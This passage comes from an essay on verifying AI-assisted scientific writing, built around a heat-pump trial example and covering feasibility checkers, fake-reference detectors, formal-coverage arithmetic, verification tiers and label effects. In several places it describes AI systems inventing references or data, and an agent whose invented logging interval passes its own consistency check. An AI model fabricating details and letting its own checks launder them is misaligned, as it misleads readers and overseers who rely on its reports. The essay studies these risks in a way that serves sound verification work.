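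A second expert rated every claim. Costello and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts' first ratings gave a kappa of 0.56. When one expert rated a claim positively and the other negatively, the claim's author revised the wording, and sometimes the rating, and the second expert rated the claim again. Kappa then rose to 0.74, so even specialists disagree to some extent about what is feasible.

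The baseline systems were o1, o3 and GPT-5, each tested three times. Agreement with the experts rose with each newer model but stayed below the agreement between experts. These models are now well out of date. Each received one prompt with instructions and examples and had to answer from memory, without web search. None used an explicit physical model, such as a simulator or a set of equations run by a program, so the results don't show how much one would add.

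Jansen and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Matter-of-Fact*. They had a language model write 8,400 claims from materials science papers, in pairs of one true and one false. Other models then had to judge each claim using only knowledge from before its paper appeared. The best accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Searching earlier papers changed accuracy by at most two points compared with giving the model 20 worked examples. Letting the models write and run Python code, including small simulations, lowered accuracy by two to nine points, depending on the model. The models chose what code to write, so the result is evidence against improvised simulations but not against tested ones.

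When given the source paper, the two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 96% and 100% right, though the second figure comes from a subset of the claims. Finding a result in a paper is much easier than predicting it. The test also uses "infeasible" loosely, because a false claim about a material's measured properties may still describe a possible result.

Partial evidence can make such judgements worse. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models different parts of the evidence for 615 of these claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67% of the time with no evidence, and 69% with half of the results and no descriptions of the experiments. With descriptions of half of the experiments and no results, it was right only 48% of the time. Three other models showed a similar drop, but GPT-5.1 hardly changed. A checker that finds only the methods section of an earlier heat-pump trial may therefore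 do better to return "unresolved" than to guess what the trial found.

The teams in the programme have built more elaborate systems than these baselines. According to Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*, they had 48 hours to assess a set of materials claims, and all of them reached "moderate" agreement with human experts, which was DARPA's goal. In the article's example, a simulation might show that armour that supposedly repairs itself would melt on a hot day, which would make the claim infeasible. The article doesn't specify whether any team used a simulation in the test. One team member recalled that experts changed 19% of their assessments after seeing the AI analysis. The AI analysis may have included evidence they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

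Even a perfect feasibility checker couldn't determine whether sentence 8 is true. It could confirm that a 12% fall in earlier trials is feasible, but the author needs to know whether those trials found one.

### Real references that don't support the sentence

The simplest way to repair sentence 8 is to add a reference, but language models sometimes invent references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found made-up references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper also tests programs that look for such references by checking the title, authors, venue and other details.

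False alarms are the main problem. On the benchmark's public development set, checkers flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references as false. The tool with the lowest rate only looked up each paper's identifier, and it caught 22% of the false references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but flagged 16% of the genuine ones, which would be about eight in a paper with 50 genuine references. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its detection rate from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. A person therefore has to check every flagged reference.

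These programs check only that the reference exists and that its details are right. If the author cited a real paper about heat-pump noise in sentence 8, with the correct title, authors and year, the citation would pass. Someone would have to read the paper to find out that it didn't measure electricity use.

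## What a passed check leaves open

Suppose the author has corrected every error found so far in the heat-pump draft. Sentence 9 is unchanged: "Indoor temperature was logged every ten minutes." There may never have been any loggers, but no check contradicted the sentence, so a reader who learns that the draft passed has no reason to question it in particular.

A false claim can survive checking in five ways:

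- No model covers it. None of the models used so far has a rule about temperature loggers.
- The translation changes it, as when a translator turns "14 units of heat" into 4.
- The checker can't decide it. The limit on a heat pump's output depends on whether the heat comes from the air or the ground, and the trial records may not specify which.
- The model is wrong or doesn't apply. A heat-loss figure from insulated terraces could make a heater look big enough for a draughty bungalow.
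- The text and the model contain the same error, which is most likely when the same AI wrote both.

### How many false claims get through

The numbers in this example are invented. A paper makes 100 claims, of which 20 are false. Only 40% of the claims can be formalized, and 80% of the translations are faithful. The checker catches 95% of the false claims that have a faithful translation and none of the others. The number it catches is:

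20 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 6.08

Of the other 14 or so false claims, 12 have no formal version, 1.6 have an unfaithful translation, and the checker misses 0.3. If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the 32 true claims that have a formal version, it raises 1.6 false alarms. That leaves 92.3 claims without a flag, of which 13.9, or 15%, are false, compared with 20% of all claims before the check.

The 15% is an average over two very different groups:

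| Group | Claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 7.7 | 6.1 | 79% |
| Formalized and not flagged | 32.3 | 1.9 | 6% |
| Never formalized | 60.0 | 12.0 | 20% |

The check is quite informative about the claims it covers, but the other 60 are as likely to be false as they were before.

The next table shows the effect of improving one part of the process and leaving the rest alone:

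| Change | False claims caught | Share of unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.1 | 15.1% |
| Checker catches every faithfully translated false claim | 6.4 | 14.8% |
| Every translation is faithful | 7.6 | 13.7% |
| 80% of claims can be formalized | 12.2 | 9.3% |
| All claims can be formalized | 15.2 | 5.9% |
| Only 10 claims are false to begin with | 3.0 | 7.3% |

Higher coverage helps far more than a better checker. Raising coverage from 40% to 50% would catch as many false claims as making every translation faithful. But the claims nobody has formalized yet are probably the hardest to translate. If doubling the coverage halved the share of faithful translations, the checker would catch no more false claims. Halving the number of errors in the draft would help more than doubling the coverage, so careful writing is worthwhile even with a checker.

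The example also assumes that false claims are as easy to formalize as true ones. If only 4 of the 20 false claims could be formalized, the checker would catch about 3, and 18% of the unflagged claims would be false. The assumption that 80% of translations are faithful is optimistic for difficult material, where audits have found mismatches in up to 42% of statements.

### When the model doesn't fit the world

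The calculation assumes that the model is right. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, three physicists explain why testing can never fully establish this. To test a method, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. In a simulation they know it because they chose it, but the simulation may not resemble the real world. They can also use control regions, the parts of real data where they expect no new effect, but that expectation is itself an assumption. And nobody can test a method on situations that haven't been observed yet, which is where new discoveries are made.

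Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models can be wrong. Physicists sometimes train a method to give the same answer whichever of two simulators produced the data. This makes the method less sensitive to the choice of simulator, but real data may differ from what either simulator produces. Similarly, two building simulators that both ignore wind could agree closely and still underestimate how much heat a house loses on a stormy night.

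Sometimes two explanations fit the measurements equally well, however good the analysis is. The review calls this the degeneracy problem. For example, a house that loses 200 watts per degree might lose 150 through its walls and 50 through draughts, or 100 through each. A manuscript that attributes most of the loss to the walls and one that attributes half to draughts would both pass a check against the total. Someone would have to measure the draughts separately to tell which is right.

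A wrong model can also reject a true claim, as the ontology did with the gas-fired heat pump. The review gives an example from physics, where a method that strictly enforces a symmetry can't discover physics that violates it. So how seriously to take a contradiction depends on which rule the claim breaks. A claim that conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics is almost certainly wrong, but if a claim conflicts with a rule recently written for one project, the rule may well be at fault.

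The physicists recommend combining several kinds of check, testing methods under varied conditions and having other researchers examine important results, but warn that verification "cannot provide absolute guarantees". Tests under varied conditions can reveal only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for. The review explains why models fail but doesn't measure how often, so it gives no number to add to the calculation. The true share of false claims that get through could be higher than 15% by an unknown amount.

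### When the same AI wrote the text and the model

Suppose an AI agent uses the researcher's notes both to write the heat-pump draft and to fill in the formal model. If the agent invents the ten-minute logging interval, it may put that interval in both. Sentence 9 would then follow from the model and pass the check, which is worse than being left unresolved because the invented interval would look like a supported claim.

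AI-written tests can share the errors of the code they test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) considers having a second agent write the tests. This helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's misunderstanding, for example by reading its code or explanations. The paper leaves open whether a separate session of the same model is enough or the second agent must be a different model.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is φ. The share that both miss is:

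m² + φm(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI that writes code and an AI reviewer from the same model family are close to this worst case when they have no outside specification to check the code against. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 across nine models on another task. At that correlation, about 10% of errors would get past both checkers, which is half as many as get past one checker alone but more than twice as many as would get past two independent checkers.

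Using two formal languages instead of one may make shared errors less common, but two translations that agree can still both be wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. AI models translated each task either twice into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, or once into each of two languages chosen to encourage different mistakes. Among pairs in which both translations were wrong, 25.2% of the SMT-LIB pairs had the same wrong meaning on one set of tasks, compared with 21.9% of the two-language pairs. On another set, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

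A more reliable safeguard is to take the model's facts from sources the drafting AI had no part in producing. For sentence 9, these could be the loggers' files or the invoice for them. An expert should still review the general rules.

### Ranking the checks

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, rank checks on a scale with eight tiers. They use two criteria: whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. The table applies their tiers to the heat-pump trial:

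| Tier | Type of check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof | Proving the formula for a heat pump's maximum output |
| II | Running a test | Recalculating the 12% from the meter file |
| III | Physical measurement or simulation | Measuring a pump's heat output |
| IV | Comparison with sources | Reading the earlier trials |
| V | Indirect or learned score | Using a classifier trained to spot fabricated tables |
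| VI | Expert judgement | Asking an engineer whether the homes are comparable |
| VII | Agreement between AI agents, or logs | Having several agents vote on a sentence |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | Asking the drafting model if the paragraph is right |

An automatic test ranks above an expert because an AI system can mislead a person more easily than it can change the result of a calculation. This makes sense as a general rule, but it can fail in particular cases. A simulator that puts the average temperature near Paris at 7.9 °C is in tier III, and a geographer in tier VI would be right to overrule it. The boundaries between tiers are also unclear, since Ding and colleagues put learned verifiers in tier V in their discussion but in tier II in an appendix table.

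The survey argues that AI theorem provers are trustworthy because mathematics supplies a reliable checker that is easy to run, and adds, "Almost no other research domain does." Its classification seems to support this. Of the 27 areas on its scale, only formal theorem proving is in tier I. But many of the 27, such as the cost of running agents, are not fields of research in the usual sense. The survey also concentrates on computing and machine learning, so it can't show whether the claim holds for science as a whole.

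Sound checkers exist outside pure mathematics. Researchers have used Lean to expose the false theorem about two Higgs fields and to check a new result in econometric theory, and engineers have long used formal proofs to verify hardware and software. In each case, the result is a deduction from stated assumptions. But a proof assistant cannot establish that 28 households took part in a trial. The claim that only pure mathematics has sound checkers therefore holds for observations and measurements, which make up most of science, but it understates how much deduction other fields contain.

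The scale ranks checks by what a pass establishes, so it doesn't measure how useful they are for finding errors. A pass on the GRIM test for averages or the thermodynamic limit check for heat pumps establishes almost nothing, since countless wrong numbers also pass, but a failure is strong evidence of an error. The GRIM test works in any field that reports averages of whole numbers, so many fields have reliable ways to refute some of their claims, even if they have none to confirm them.

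One system can use checks from several tiers. In the survey's example, an AI agent decides where to point a telescope, and the observation shows whether the choice was good. But nothing in the system checks how the agent interprets the light the telescope collects. Even in a formal proof, the translation is a weaker step. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of a result can "launder credibility" onto the unchecked parts.

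### Where to spend expert time

Experts can't review everything that AI systems produce, so it matters which items they see. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this for AI-written solutions to difficult mathematical problems in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Few of these solutions are valid, and rejecting a valid one could mean losing a discovery. They therefore aim to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones rejected below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

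Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects, and f the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of solutions an expert has to review for each valid one found is:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Suppose 5% of the solutions are valid. Without a filter, the expert reviews 20 solutions for each valid one. The comparison method had a language model judge each solution 16 times and counted the votes. On research-level problems, with f (the share of valid solutions rejected) limited to 5%, it rejected 35.9% of the invalid solutions, which would reduce the 20 reviews to 13.8. The new method, OSVerify, used the same model and rejected 58.0% of the invalid solutions, which would reduce the reviews to 9.4.

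OSVerify separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it matters. It splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts, and a model looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part. A separate call to the model then classes each proposed error as substantial, minor or not real. OSVerify repeats this call 16 times for each error and rejects the solution if enough of the votes on any one error are "substantial". The method works because judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole solution.

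Compared with voting, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions experts would have to review by 46% on average across three sets of problems, and by 57% after extra training for the model that judges the errors. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. But they chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested on, so the share of valid solutions rejected could exceed 5% on new problems. They also tested only mathematics, where what counts as a fatal error is clearer than in most fields.

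OSVerify also reviewed 11 preprints from OpenAI using stronger models and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. A filter that rejected every paper containing an error would have discarded all 11 valid results, which is a good reason to separate minor errors from substantial ones.

A draft needs a different policy, because most of its claims are probably true and a flagged claim goes back to the author instead of being discarded. A false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve, so the author can accept more of them. In the invented example, if an expert has time to review 20 claims and recognizes every error, reviewing 20 at random would find 4 false claims. If the expert reviewed the flagged claims first, they would find about 8.5 in total by spending the remaining time on claims that were never formalized, but only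 6.8 by spending it on claims that passed.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes a similar division, with automated checks for everything, human review of flagged items and a random sample of the rest, and full review of high-stakes claims. Nobody has tested the proposal, but random samples can reveal errors that the checker cannot detect. They need to be fairly large, though. If 2 of the 32 claims that passed are false, a random sample of 12 would miss both about 38% of the time.

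The expert should also consider what depends on each claim. If sentence 9 is false, the paper misdescribes its measurements, but if the causal claim in sentence 6 is false, a government might pay for a subsidy that doesn't make anyone more comfortable. The causal claim should get a full review even if no program flags it.

### Does a label lend trust to unchecked claims?

If a paper is labeled "formally checked", readers may assume that every sentence passed a check. In the invented example, a reader who thought all 100 claims had been formalized would expect 94% of the unflagged ones to be true. For claims that were never formalized, such as sentence 9, the reader should expect 80% to be true.

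The closest evidence comes from research on news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. These participants rated the headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate than the other participants did, even when those headlines were false. Trusting a headline more because it has no warning can be reasonable, since it may have passed a check, but the reader can't tell whether anyone checked it.

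A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing online. Warnings on some headlines again made people more willing to share the others. When some of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" label, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people could now tell that an unlabelled headline had not been checked. A general note explaining how the labels work may not be enough, since the effect persists even when people know the labelling policy, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

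There is only slight evidence of the same effect in longer texts. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies on web pages. One study participant said readers might assume that unhighlighted text was fine, but the researchers did not measure whether this happened.

Studies of labels for whole products are more reassuring. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000. Some read that their automated adviser had been mathematically proven to work correctly, while others read nothing about its quality. Those who read about the proof did not trust the adviser more, rating their trust at an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for the others. They invested slightly more, an average of about €56,000 compared with €52,000, but the difference could easily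 be due to chance. They felt that they understood the adviser better, although the description of the proof explained little about how it worked. The money was imaginary, and the description stated what the proof did not cover, which a short label on a paper might leave out.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university course where a tutor had checked AI-written study materials and labelled them "AI-generated and academically verified". In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use the materials but not as a reason to stop checking them. This evidence is fairly weak because it is what students told a research assistant, and nobody measured how carefully they read.

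None of these experiments put a "formally checked" label on a research text, so the worry remains untested for such texts. The headline experiments still suggest an easy precaution, labelling each claim separately and marking unchecked claims as clearly as checked ones. Sentence 9 would be labelled "not checked", and the author could then open the loggers' files, if there are any.
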